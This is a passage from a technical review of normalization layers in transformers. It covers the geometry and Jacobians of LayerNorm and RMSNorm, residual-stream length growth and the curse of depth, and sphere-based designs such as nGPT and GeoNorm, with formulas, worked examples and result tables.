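The shift $\beta$, which RMSNorm usually lacks, moves the ellipsoid's center from the origin to $\beta$. In the example, a shift of (0, 0, 5) puts the third coordinate of every output between 2.17 and 7.83, so no input can make that coordinate negative.

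In trained models the gain can change lengths considerably. With all gains equal to 1 and no shift, every output would have length 45.3 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, whose width is 2,048, and 64 in Llama 3 8B, whose width is 4,096. After the normalization before attention, Gupta and colleagues measured average lengths of 6.7 in GPT-Neo and 29.5 in Llama. They describe the effect of gain and shift on length as marginal, but these figures show a large effect.

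The constant $\varepsilon$ pulls every output slightly inside the ellipsoid. Riechers writes the complete LayerNorm map as

$$y=\sqrt d\;G\,\frac{Px}{\sqrt{\|Px\|^2+d\varepsilon}}+\beta .$$

Before the gain and shift, the output has length $\sqrt d\,/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon/\sigma^2}$. With PyTorch's default of $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the output for (1, 2, 3) falls short of the sphere by less than a thousandth of a percent. The shortfall reaches 1% when the standard deviation $\sigma$ drops to about 0.022. For (0.001, 0.002, 0.003), the output has a quarter of the full length $\sqrt d$. An input with equal coordinates, such as (5, 5, 5), maps to the center of the sphere.

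### Why later layers cannot restore the length

The learned gains and shifts cannot restore every vector's mean and scale, and adding more parameters would not help, because different inputs can have the same normalized output. LayerNorm and RMSNorm each map (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same output, so any later computation that has access only to this output produces the same result for both. LayerNorm also maps (1, 2, 3) and (6, 7, 8), which differ only in their mean, to the same output.

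In theory, $\varepsilon$ makes the output depend slightly on the input's length, because longer inputs produce outputs slightly closer to the surface. For (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), however, the outputs differ by less than one part in 100,000. Neighboring numbers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, differ by at least 0.4%, so rounding would normally erase this difference.

A pre-norm transformer normalizes only the copy that a block reads, so the residual stream keeps its length. A block computes the same update for stream vectors $x$ and $10x$, but the update turns the longer vector less. If the update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream, it turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees and one of length 10 by 5.7 degrees. A post-norm transformer normalizes the stream itself, which discards its original length.

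A network can also preserve a vector's length by encoding it in the vector's direction before normalization. Suppose it appends a fourth coordinate with the constant value 1,000 to (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). The new vectors have lengths of 1,000.0 and 1,000.7, so RMSNorm divides them by almost the same number. The first three coordinates of the second output are still 9.99 times as large as those of the first. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* uses this construction in a proof. The error shrinks as the inverse square of the constant. LayerNorm needs two extra coordinates, chosen so that the whole vector has mean zero.

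### How the output responds to small changes

The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Multiplying it by a small change in the input gives the approximate change in the output. For RMSNorm, let $r=\|x\|$ and $u=x/r$. A small change $h$ in the input changes the length by approximately $u\cdot h$, so the quotient rule gives

$$R(x+h)-R(x)\approx\sqrt d\left(\frac hr-\frac{x\,(u\cdot h)}{r^2}\right)=\frac{\sqrt d}{r}\,\bigl(h-u\,(u\cdot h)\bigr).$$

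The Jacobian is therefore

$$J_R=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\,(I-uu^\top).$$

LayerNorm applies $R$ to $Px$. With $v=Px/\|Px\|$, the chain rule gives

$$J_L=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|Px\|}\,(I-vv^\top)\,P=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|Px\|}\,\bigl(I-\hat{\mathbf 1}\hat{\mathbf 1}^\top-vv^\top\bigr).$$

The second equality holds because $v$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$. This also makes the matrix in the last bracket an orthogonal projection, as *KiteNorm* (2026) proves in detail. The matrix removes two directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

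Each Jacobian combines a projection with a rescaling. The projection removes any change along the vector itself, because that alters only the length, which normalization discards. LayerNorm also removes any change along the uniform vector. The rescaling divides the remaining change by the normalization scale, so doubling a vector's length halves the output's sensitivity to a given change. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes this as a counterweight to layers that stretch their inputs, because if an earlier layer has made a vector longer, the next normalization shrinks perturbations by the same factor.

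At (1, 2, 3), LayerNorm's Jacobian removes the directions (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). Only the direction (1, −2, 1) remains, which is tangent to the circle at the output. The scaling factor is $\sqrt3/\sqrt2\approx1.22$, so adding (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) to the input should change the output by about (0.012, −0.024, 0.012), and direct calculation agrees to within 0.001 in every coordinate. Adding the same vector to (10, 20, 30) changes the output by a tenth as much.

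Vector lengths vary enough in practice for this to matter. Gupta and colleagues found that the token vectors entering Llama 3 8B's layers had an average length of 12.1 and a maximum of 549. Before the gain, RMSNorm multiplies a small sideways change by 5.3 at the average length but by only 0.12 at the maximum. It amplifies changes to shorter vectors even more. At some layers of OLMo 2, the normalization after the feed-forward block receives an unusually short vector for the beginning-of-text token. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) limits the scaling factor to keep such tokens from dominating the gradients.

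With $\varepsilon$ in the formula, LayerNorm no longer removes changes along the vector completely. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the Jacobian

$$J_{L,\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\left(P-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\,vv^\top\right),$$

which multiplies no change by more than $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 1,000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. For the input (0.001, 0.002, 0.003), the factor is about 775 for a sideways change and still 465 for a change along $Px$. For (1, 2, 3), the second factor is only about two millionths.

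During training, gradients pass backward through the same matrices, so a gradient that has passed through a normalization has no component along the normalized vector when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The scaling factor also explains a result by Zhang and Sennrich for a layer that computes $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wz)$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the product of a backward signal and the input $z$. Doubling either $z$ or $W$ doubles the length of $Wz$, which halves the backward signal. If $z$ was doubled, the larger input cancels this change and the gradient stays the same. If $W$ was doubled, $z$ is unchanged, so the gradient halves. Large weights therefore receive smaller gradients, much as they do with BatchNorm.

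A deep model applies many normalizations in succession, and each removes a direction or two. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian in random networks of feed-forward blocks without attention, before training. Effective rank is high when a matrix responds to many directions with similar strength. The projections barely reduced this rank, and the rescaling mattered far more. In pre-norm networks, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so later blocks become less sensitive and more of the gradient bypasses them through the residual additions, which preserve rank. In post-norm networks, the blocks keep their relative strength and the rank collapses. The initial rank also predicted which networks could be trained on CIFAR-10.

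### Angles and rotations in seven language models

Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven pretrained language models and recorded the vectors before and after each normalization. They measured the angle between each incoming vector and the uniform vector, and how far the normalization, including its gain and shift, rotated the incoming vector. The table lists both angles, averaged over all layers. GPT-J has only one rotation figure because its attention and feed-forward blocks share a normalization.

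| Model | Normalization | Width | Angle to the uniform vector (mean ± standard deviation) | Rotation before attention | Rotation before feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.5° ± 3.2° | 30.5° | 32.7° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.6° ± 1.8° | 49.1° | 52.8° |
| Pythia 1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.9° ± 1.8° | 12.4° | 21.7° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.7° ± 1.7° | 19.6° | – |
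| Pythia 6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.3° ± 1.6° | 11.0° | 28.7° |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.5° ± 0.15° | 17.1° | 23.5° |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.0° ± 0.15° | 19.6° | 24.6° |

Dividing a vector by a positive number does not rotate it, and RMSNorm in the Llama models has no shift, so all of the rotation in those models comes from the gain. In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean also rotates the vector. If the vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the uniform vector, the subtraction rotates it by $|90°-\theta|$. This angle is about 11 degrees in GPT-2 XL and typically about 2 degrees or less in the other LayerNorm models. Gain and shift must account for most of the remaining rotation.

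The rotation therefore depends on whether the gains are counted as part of the normalization layer. Moving a Llama model's gains into the weight matrices that follow them leaves its predictions unchanged, apart from rounding, but reduces every rotation in the table to zero. The measured angles reflect how unequal the gains are along the directions the vectors use, not a rotation inherent in normalizing.

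### How far the centering is redundant

Gupta and colleagues found that in six of the seven models, the vectors entering LayerNorm are almost perpendicular to the uniform vector on average, so subtracting the mean removes almost nothing. They conclude that this step is redundant at inference and recommend RMSNorm, which requires less computation.

The component along the uniform vector is small for a typical token. It accounts for a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the squared length, which is about 0.05% at GPT-J's average angle and 4% at GPT-2 XL's. Even at 4%, removing the component shortens the vector by only 2%.

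Chance would also produce an average near 90 degrees. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. At width 4,096, the angle between random vectors and the uniform vector would average 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. In an early version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that near-perpendicular vectors are unsurprising in high dimensions. In the published version, they compared the uniform vector with two arbitrary vectors in models they trained themselves and found an average angle of 90 degrees for all three.

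This comparison supports the view that the uniform vector is an ordinary direction and gives no reason to think that models learn to avoid it. GPT-2 XL is the clear exception, with an average angle that differs from 90 degrees by about eight times the random standard deviation. The spread of angles is wider than random in the LayerNorm models and narrower in the Llama models, where the standard deviation is a sixth of the random value.

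The LayerNorm models are weak evidence in any case. If every block and the unembedding read the stream through LayerNorm, the component along the uniform vector has no effect on the predictions, so the training loss does not directly constrain it. Its size is a side effect of the rest of training, and in GPT-2 XL it is larger than chance would predict. The two Llama models are more informative because RMSNorm would have let them use the direction, and on average they did not use it noticeably.

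Averages over a million tokens can also hide exceptional ones. If one token in a thousand made a 45-degree angle with the uniform vector, the average would move by only 0.045 degrees. These tokens would add a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees, which is compatible with the spreads in the LayerNorm models but not with those in the Llama models. A token's vector can be very long without being exceptional in this sense. If a single huge coordinate dominates a vector of width 4,096, its angle to the uniform vector is still about 89 or 91 degrees.

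Gupta and colleagues measured angles but did not test how removing the centering from a trained LayerNorm model affects its predictions. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a way to remove it without approximation in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. Every vector in the residual stream is a sum of outputs from linear layers and embedding tables. If each output has mean zero, their sum does too, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm then give the same result.

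To achieve this, Guo and colleagues replace each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $PW$, which subtracts each column's mean from its entries. The column (1, 2, 6), for instance, becomes (−2, −1, 3). This removes only the component that LayerNorm would have removed anyway. Guo and colleagues found that they could convert all the LayerNorms in GPT-2, BERT, Phi, BLOOM, OPT and the vision transformer ViT. On five of the language models, the conversion reduced running time by about 2% to 12% without changing the outputs.

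The conversion works for every token, whatever its angle to the uniform vector. Once the weights absorb the centering step, repeating it at inference changes nothing. Deleting the step from a LayerNorm model without changing the weights is an approximation, and the small average angles suggest only that the error would usually be small.

LayerNorm's centering may also affect training, because it removes the uniform component from gradients as well as from activations. Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. With both methods, the average angle between the activations and the uniform vector was about 90 degrees at every checkpoint. However, the first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps, and this angle does not measure how centering changes the gradients.

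Guo and colleagues prove that their converted network also trains identically to the original if every layer feeding the normalization preserves the zero mean. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, breaks this condition. They therefore compared LayerNorm, plain RMSNorm and their converted version in experiments. On a small translation dataset, plain RMSNorm fell behind the other two after the first 100 of 1,000 passes through the data. It was also less stable in a text-classification task. In simple feed-forward networks, LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input within a narrower range.

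The advantage did not appear on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where a vision transformer reached 57.3% accuracy with LayerNorm and 57.1% with RMSNorm, a difference within the variation between runs. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model that they had pretrained with LayerNorm, the test loss was 0.255 with LayerNorm, 0.253 after a switch to plain RMSNorm with centered weights, and 0.243 with RMSNorm and weights that stayed centered throughout. Centering can thus help in some small training runs, but language models probably do not need it, given the success of large RMSNorm models.

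## How long residual-stream vectors grow, and designs that fix their length

In a pre-norm transformer, each block normalizes only its own copy of the residual stream, so the vectors in the stream itself are not confined to a sphere. In trained models these vectors usually grow longer with depth, so an update of the same size changes their direction less.

### Lengths before and after normalization

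Gupta and colleagues plotted the length of the residual-stream vectors at each layer of the seven language models described above. The lengths grew with depth, most steeply in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and normalization brought them back into a narrow range. The table gives the mean length and standard deviation over all layers, before and after the normalization that precedes attention. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

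| Model | Stream length | Length after normalization | Drop in spread | Drop in spread relative to mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 236.9 ± 37.0 | 21.4 ± 0.47 | 79-fold | 7-fold |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 811.8 ± 40.3 | 6.7 ± 0.26 | 155-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Pythia 1.4B | 77.9 ± 13.2 | 46.0 ± 1.11 | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| GPT-J 6B | 110.9 ± 30.0 | 49.4 ± 1.31 | 23-fold | 10-fold |
| Pythia 6.9B | 216.0 ± 24.6 | 79.7 ± 1.56 | 16-fold | 6-fold |
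| Llama 2 7B | 44.3 ± 19.6 | 26.2 ± 0.56 | 35-fold | 21-fold |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1 ± 3.2 | 29.5 ± 0.59 | 5-fold | 13-fold |

Gupta and colleagues describe the drop in spread as 10- to 100-fold, although their figures range from 5 to 155. Much of the drop is a change of scale. GPT-Neo's vectors become 121 times shorter on average, and dividing them all by 121 would reduce the spread by the same factor. Relative to the mean length, the spread falls by a factor of 1.3 to 21. The remaining spread, 2% to 4% of the mean length, comes from the gain and shift, since every vector has length $\sqrt d$ before they are applied.

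Some growth is unavoidable when a model keeps adding vectors. If the updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add, so the sum of $k$ updates has length $\sqrt k$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes this calculation for independent random vectors and adds that a later block can overwrite the stream only with an update about as long as the stream. Later blocks in trained models do write longer updates, probably by raising the gains, because regularization keeps the weight matrices small.

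This compensation speeds up the growth. If every update is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, each block multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$, and 64 blocks make it more than 1,200 times as long. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the stream's variance increased linearly with depth at initialization, but roughly exponentially after training on 6.3 billion tokens.

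### How far an update turns the stream

The next block receives only the stream's direction, so what matters is the angle by which an update turns the stream. Let $u_\perp$ be the length of the part of the update perpendicular to the stream vector $x$, and $u_\parallel$ the signed length of the part along it. The angle $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{u_\perp}{\|x\|+u_\parallel},\qquad \|x\|+u_\parallel>0 .$$

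An update of length 10 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, as in the earlier example, and a stream of length 1,000 by only 0.57 degrees. Changing the update's direction can increase these angles only slightly, because an update $u$ shorter than the stream $x$ can turn it by at most $\arcsin(\|u\|/\|x\|)$, which is 5.74 degrees for the stream of length 100.

The angle by which a block turns the stream depends on the ratio of the update's length to the stream's, so a long stream does not by itself make later blocks unimportant. Suppose the initial vector and all the updates have equal lengths and are perpendicular to one another. The $k$-th update then turns the stream by $\arctan(1/\sqrt k)$, which is 45 degrees for the first, 18 degrees for the ninth and 7.1 degrees for the 64th. In the exponential example, where each update is half as long as the stream,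 every block turns the stream by 26.6 degrees.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the later layers of pre-norm language models contribute much less than the earlier ones. (A layer here is an attention block and the feed-forward block after it.) They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and tested each shortened model, without retraining, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Removing an early layer lowered the score sharply, but many layers beyond the 18th could be removed with little loss, and removing some of them raised the score. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the later layers mattered more.

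They also measured the angle between the stream vectors entering different layers, averaged over 256,000 tokens. In Llama 2 13B, this angle was close to zero throughout the last third of the model. DeepSeek 7B is a weaker example. Its angular distance, which is the angle divided by 180 degrees, fell below 0.2 after layer 18, but 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees, which is still a considerable angle.

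BERT differs from the other models in its training task as well as its normalization. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two Llama-type models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. They found the same contrast, in that most of the pre-norm model's layers after the first could be removed with little loss of performance, while the post-norm model depended on its later layers. Yet the two models had almost the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better), 26.73 for pre-norm and 26.95 for post-norm, so at this size the pre-norm model's unequal use of layers did not put it at a visible disadvantage.

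The proposed cause is the growing normalization scale. The Jacobian of a pre-norm block $x+f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ is

$$I+J_f\,J_{\mathrm{Norm}},$$

and $J_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ shrinks in proportion to one over the scale. When the stream becomes long and $J_f$ doesn't grow to match, the block's Jacobian approaches the identity matrix. Sun and colleagues found nearly diagonal Jacobians in the later layers of Llama 2 7B. But a block can have an identity Jacobian and still turn the stream, for instance by adding the same long vector to every input. The Jacobian measures how the update responds to changes in the input, and the removal and angle measurements are needed to show that the update itself matters little.

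Their theory of the growth leaves a wide range. Assuming independent, normally distributed activations and weights, Sun and colleagues bound the stream's variance between linear and exponential growth in depth. The recursion behind these bounds, if we set its unspecified constants to 1, is

$$\sigma_{\ell+1}^2=\sigma_\ell^2\left(1+\frac1{\sigma_\ell}\right)=\sigma_\ell^2+\sigma_\ell .$$

The standard deviation then rises by about ½ per layer, so the variance grows quadratically with depth. Exponential growth requires an effect that the recursion omits, such as later blocks learning to add longer updates.

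### Scaling down what later blocks read

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized vector in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$. Layer 25, for example, receives a vector one fifth as long as usual and tends to add a shorter update to the stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance in the last layer from about 175 to 25. With scaling, later layers changed the stream's direction more, and removing them did more harm.

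Perplexity improved at every model size tested, from 26.73 to 25.76 with 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 with one billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final training loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes adopting the method.

It is less clear why the scaling works. A block's learned gain could absorb the factor $1/\sqrt\ell$, so the scaling adds nothing to what the model can compute. It also doesn't give later blocks more influence at the start of training. If each layer again adds a perpendicular update of equal length, and the scaling divides the $\ell$-th by $\sqrt\ell$, the stream grows more slowly, but later updates are even smaller relative to it than they would be without scaling. The 64th update then turns the stream by 3.0 degrees instead of 7.1. Any greater use of later layers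 must therefore develop during training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports the opposite in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With LayerNorm Scaling, predictions read from intermediate layers stopped improving sooner than in the baseline, which suggests the models relied less on their later layers. The best place to apply the scaling factor also varies. In a vision transformer, Sun and colleagues found that scaling after the normalization lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 66.4%, while scaling the blocks' outputs raised it to 68.8%.

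### Post-norm, pre-norm and normalizing on both sides

Post-norm keeps the stream's length fixed but shrinks its older contents. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the normalization divides both by $\sqrt2$. After ten such blocks, the part of the stream that came from the initial vector is 1/32 of its original length. Gradients passing backward along the residual path shrink in the same way. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, identify this as the main reason deep post-norm models fail to train. Their design, Keel, modifies the residual path. It trained at more than 1,000 layers and outperformed pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

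Kim and colleagues use the name Peri-LN for normalizing on both sides of a block, as Gemma 3 does:

$$x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{Norm}\bigl(f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\bigr).$$

If all gains are 1 and there is no shift, every update has length $\sqrt d$. As long as the updates are roughly perpendicular to the stream, the stream's squared length grows linearly and its turning angles follow the $\arctan(1/\sqrt k)$ pattern. The output gain is learned, so training can change both the growth and the angles.

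Normalizing the output also limits the gradients. A feed-forward block multiplies a vector $h$ of hidden activations by a final weight matrix. In pre-norm, the gradient for this matrix grows in proportion to $\|h\|$, so one extreme activation can cause a very large weight change. In Peri-LN, the gradient is at most proportional to $\|h\|/\|a\|$, where $a$ is the block's output before normalization. Multiplying $h$ by ten also multiplies $a$ by ten (ignoring biases), so the bound stays the same.

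Kim and colleagues compared the three placements by training models on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds and a range of learning rates. At 400 million parameters, the evaluation loss was 7.46 for post-norm, 3.43 for pre-norm and 3.34 for Peri-LN. At 1.5 billion parameters, the losses were 5.38, 3.29 and 3.18, in the same order. Peri-LN's average benchmark score at the larger size was 56.6, compared with 53.7 for pre-norm. Peri-LN's scores also varied less between seeds.

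*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large language model that normalizes each sublayer's input and output and initializes the output gain to $c/\sqrt L$, where $c$ is a constant and $L$ is the number of layers. Each attention update then starts with squared length $c^2d/L$, so $L$ perpendicular updates add $c^2d$ to the residual vector's squared length, regardless of depth.

The advantage of normalizing on both sides may not extend to very deep models. Srivastava and Kanan compared their own method, LayerRoPE, with existing normalization placements in models of up to 512 layers. The results below are for a shared learning rate.

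| Placement | Stream length | Result as depth increased |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Constant before the gain | Diverged from 192 layers |
| Pre-norm | Grows freely | Stopped improving after 256 layers, worse at 512 |
| Normalization on both sides | Grows by limited steps | Worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-norm with LayerNorm Scaling | Grows more slowly | Worse beyond 96 layers |

Post-norm, Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling still broke down when the learning rate was tuned separately for each method and depth. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, but the results at 512 layers come from a single seed. Plain pre-norm, which controls length the least, remained usable at greater depth than Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, which were meant to improve on it.

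### From nGPT to rotations on a sphere

Several designs remove length growth altogether by keeping the stream on a sphere. In the normalized transformer, or nGPT, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, give the stream, the embeddings and the vectors that make up the weight matrices length 1. A block's output $b$ also has length 1, and the stream moves part of the way towards it:

$$h\leftarrow\frac{h+\alpha\odot(b-h)}{\|h+\alpha\odot(b-h)\|}.$$

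Here $\alpha$ holds a learned step size for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If $h=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and both step sizes are 0.1, the sum is (0.9, 0.1), so the stream turns by 6.3 degrees, regardless of depth.

Loshchilov and colleagues report that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer to reach the same accuracy. Because nGPT also normalizes the weights, this speedup may not come from the constant-length stream alone. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to mixture-of-experts models that combine transformer layers with Mamba-2, another type of sequence layer, and introduces a new optimizer and learning-rate schedule for it.

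Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNorm*, leave the blocks unchanged and replace the addition by a rotation. For a stream vector $x$ and a block output $s$, they first remove the part of $s$ that points along $x$:

$$v=s-\frac{x\cdot s}{\|x\|^2}\,x .$$

The vector $v$ is tangent to the sphere of radius $\|x\|$ at $x$. They then rotate $x$ towards $v$ by an angle $\theta$ proportional to the length of $v$:

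$$x'=\cos\theta\;x+\|x\|\sin\theta\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad \theta=\alpha_k\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Since $x$ and $v$ are perpendicular, $\|x'\|^2=\|x\|^2(\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=\|x\|^2$. The step size $\alpha_k$ depends on the position $k$ in the network.

For example, let $x=(10,0)$, $s=(3,2)$ and $\alpha_k=1$. The tangent part is $v=(0,2)$ and the angle is 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, which gives $x'=(9.80,1.99)$. Post-norm instead adds $s$ and rescales to length 10, which gives $(9.88,1.52)$, a turn of 8.7 degrees.

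Zheng and colleagues argue that rescaling after an addition distorts the direction of the update. In the example, the distortion changes only the angle of the turn, because both results lie in the plane spanned by $x$ and $s$, so both methods move the stream along the same circle. The part of $s$ along $x$ reduces the turn in post-norm and has no effect in GeoNorm. A GeoNorm block therefore cannot shorten or lengthen the stream to make it easier or harder for later blocks to turn, as a pre-norm block can.

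GeoNorm had a lower loss than pre-norm at every model size tested. On a collection of books, GeoNorm's loss was 3.404 and pre-norm's was 3.444 with 125 million parameters, and with 1.3 billion the losses were 3.176 and 3.207. Of the schedules tested, the best made $\alpha_k$ proportional to $1/k$, so later blocks turned the stream less for the same output. This complicates the diagnosis behind the curse of depth, because smaller turns in later layers worked best even when a fixed length made equal turns possible at every depth.

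*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* generalizes GeoNorm by changing how an update's relative length determines the angle. With $\beta=\alpha\|v\|/\|x\|$, the rotation angle is

$$\theta=p\,\arctan(\beta/p).$$

Setting $p=1$ is the same as adding $\alpha v$ and rescaling to the original length. Setting $p=2$ gives the Cayley retraction, another standard map, and GeoNorm is the limit as $p$ goes to infinity. The three rotation angles all lie between 11.3 and 11.5 degrees for $\beta=0.2$, but they are 45, 53 and 57 degrees, respectively, for $\beta=1$. A finite $p$ limits the rotation to less than $90p$ degrees, however long the update is.

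These models set the stream's length once, before the first block, with a learned radius. Their step sizes include a factor of $1/\sqrt\ell$, where $\ell$ is the block's position. In pre-norm models, the angle by which each block turns the stream shrinks at about the same rate when all updates have equal length.

### Results at 12, 24 and 36 layers

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* compares the designs in nanoGPT, an open-source program for training GPT-2-style models. The models have 12, 24 or 36 layers, with about 0.12, 0.35 or 0.77 billion parameters respectively. The table shows validation losses on two web-text datasets, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText (lower is better).

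| Design | FineWeb-Edu: 12 / 24 / 36 layers | OpenWebText: 12 / 24 / 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3.071 / 2.976 / 2.866 | 3.061 / 4.716 / 2.879 |
| Peri-LN | 3.088 / 2.949 / 2.844 | 3.089 / 2.973 / 2.850 |
| GeoNorm | 3.185 / 3.088 / 2.958 | 3.206 / 3.039 / 3.017 |
| Rotation, $p=0.5$ | 3.086 / 2.828 / 2.833 | 3.085 / 2.955 / 2.847 |
| Rotation, $p=1$ | 3.109 / 2.822 / 2.832 | 3.082 / 2.954 / 2.822 |
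| Rotation, $p=2$ | 3.114 / 2.824 / 2.834 | 3.081 / 2.955 / 2.861 |

Pre-norm was best at 12 layers. At 24 and 36 layers, $p=1$ had the lowest loss on both datasets. Its lead over Peri-LN was 0.127 at 24 layers on FineWeb-Edu but only 0.012 to 0.028 in the other three comparisons. The large lead looks anomalous, because the 36-layer model with $p=1$ did slightly worse than the 24-layer one, although it had more than twice as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Pre-norm, Peri-LN and GeoNorm all improved by at least 0.1 from 24 to 36 layers. The pre-norm loss of 4.716 comes from an unstable run, so it is little evidence of how well a stable pre-norm model would have done.

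GeoNorm was worse than pre-norm in every setting except the one with the unstable run, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' results. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* concludes that a finite $p$ is better than GeoNorm's map, but the formulas make it doubtful that the map alone explains the difference in loss. With a limit of 45 degrees per block, which both papers recommend for these maps, GeoNorm's angle exceeds that for $p=2$ by at most about 2 degrees at the same $\beta$. Yet the losses for GeoNorm and $p=2$ differ by 0.264 on FineWeb-Edu at 24 layers. Differences in the step sizes or in the learned initial radius may account for much of this.

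All these runs used one random seed and about 6.55 billion training tokens, so the small differences could be due to chance. Keel was among the weakest designs here and failed to train at 12 layers on FineWeb-Edu, although it outperformed pre-norm at 64 to 1,024 layers in Chen and Wei's experiments. A ranking at 36 layers may therefore be a poor guide to how the designs compare in much deeper models.

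## Why transformer vectors crowd into few directions, and what normalization contributes

In many trained transformers, the vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions, although a space of several hundred dimensions has ample room for them to be nearly perpendicular. This uneven use of directions is called anisotropy, and Wu and colleagues observed it in four pretrained models. Normalization is a plausible cause because it acts on every token in every block. But RMSNorm's division leaves every angle unchanged, and LayerNorm's centering turned vectors only slightly in most of the models discussed earlier. Any larger contribution from normalization must come from the learned gain and shift, or from how the rest of the network adapts to the division.

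### What the average cosine measures

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. Let $u=x/\|x\|$ be the direction of one token's vector, and let $u'$ be the direction for a second token, drawn independently. Then

$$A=\mathbb E[u\cdot u']=\mathbb E[u]\cdot\mathbb E[u']=\|\mathbb E[u]\|^2 .$$

The average cosine $A$ is the squared length of the average direction. It is 0 when the directions cancel and 1 when they are all the same. It does not detect crowding that has no common direction. If half the vectors point one way along a line and half point the other way, $A$ is 0 although every vector lies on that line. The average absolute cosine, which Wu and colleagues used, would be 1 in this case.

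A single coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. BERT-base vectors have 768 coordinates. Suppose 767 of them are 1 or −1 at random and the last is 30 for every token. The products of the random coordinates cancel on average, so the cosine between two tokens' vectors is about 900/(900 + 767), or 0.54. If we set the last coordinate to zero, the cosine falls to about 0, although the other 767 coordinates haven't changed.

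In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found almost this situation in BERT and its successor RoBERTa. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 was the largest in every vector they examined, and coordinate 77 was the smallest in 88% of them. The average cosine similarity between random tokens exceeded 0.5 beyond the first layer. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero made both models' vectors nearly isotropic, so the narrow cone described in earlier work lay mostly along one or two coordinate axes.

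### How a shift or a gain can align vectors

LayerNorm adds the same shift $\beta$ to every vector. Suppose all gains are 1, and let $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ be the normalized vectors of two unrelated tokens, each of length $\sqrt d$. With $b=\|\beta\|$, their inner product after the shift is

$$(\hat y+\beta)\cdot(\hat y'+\beta)=\hat y\cdot\hat y'+\beta\cdot(\hat y+\hat y')+b^2 .$$

If the two directions are unrelated to each other and to $\beta$, every term except $b^2$ averages to zero. By the same argument, each squared length is about $d+b^2$. The expected cosine is therefore close to

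$$\frac{b^2}{d+b^2}.$$

At width 768, a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate has $b^2=192$ and gives an average cosine of 0.2. A shift of 13.9 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere has the same length and effect. When the shift is as long as the normalized vectors, the average cosine is 0.5.

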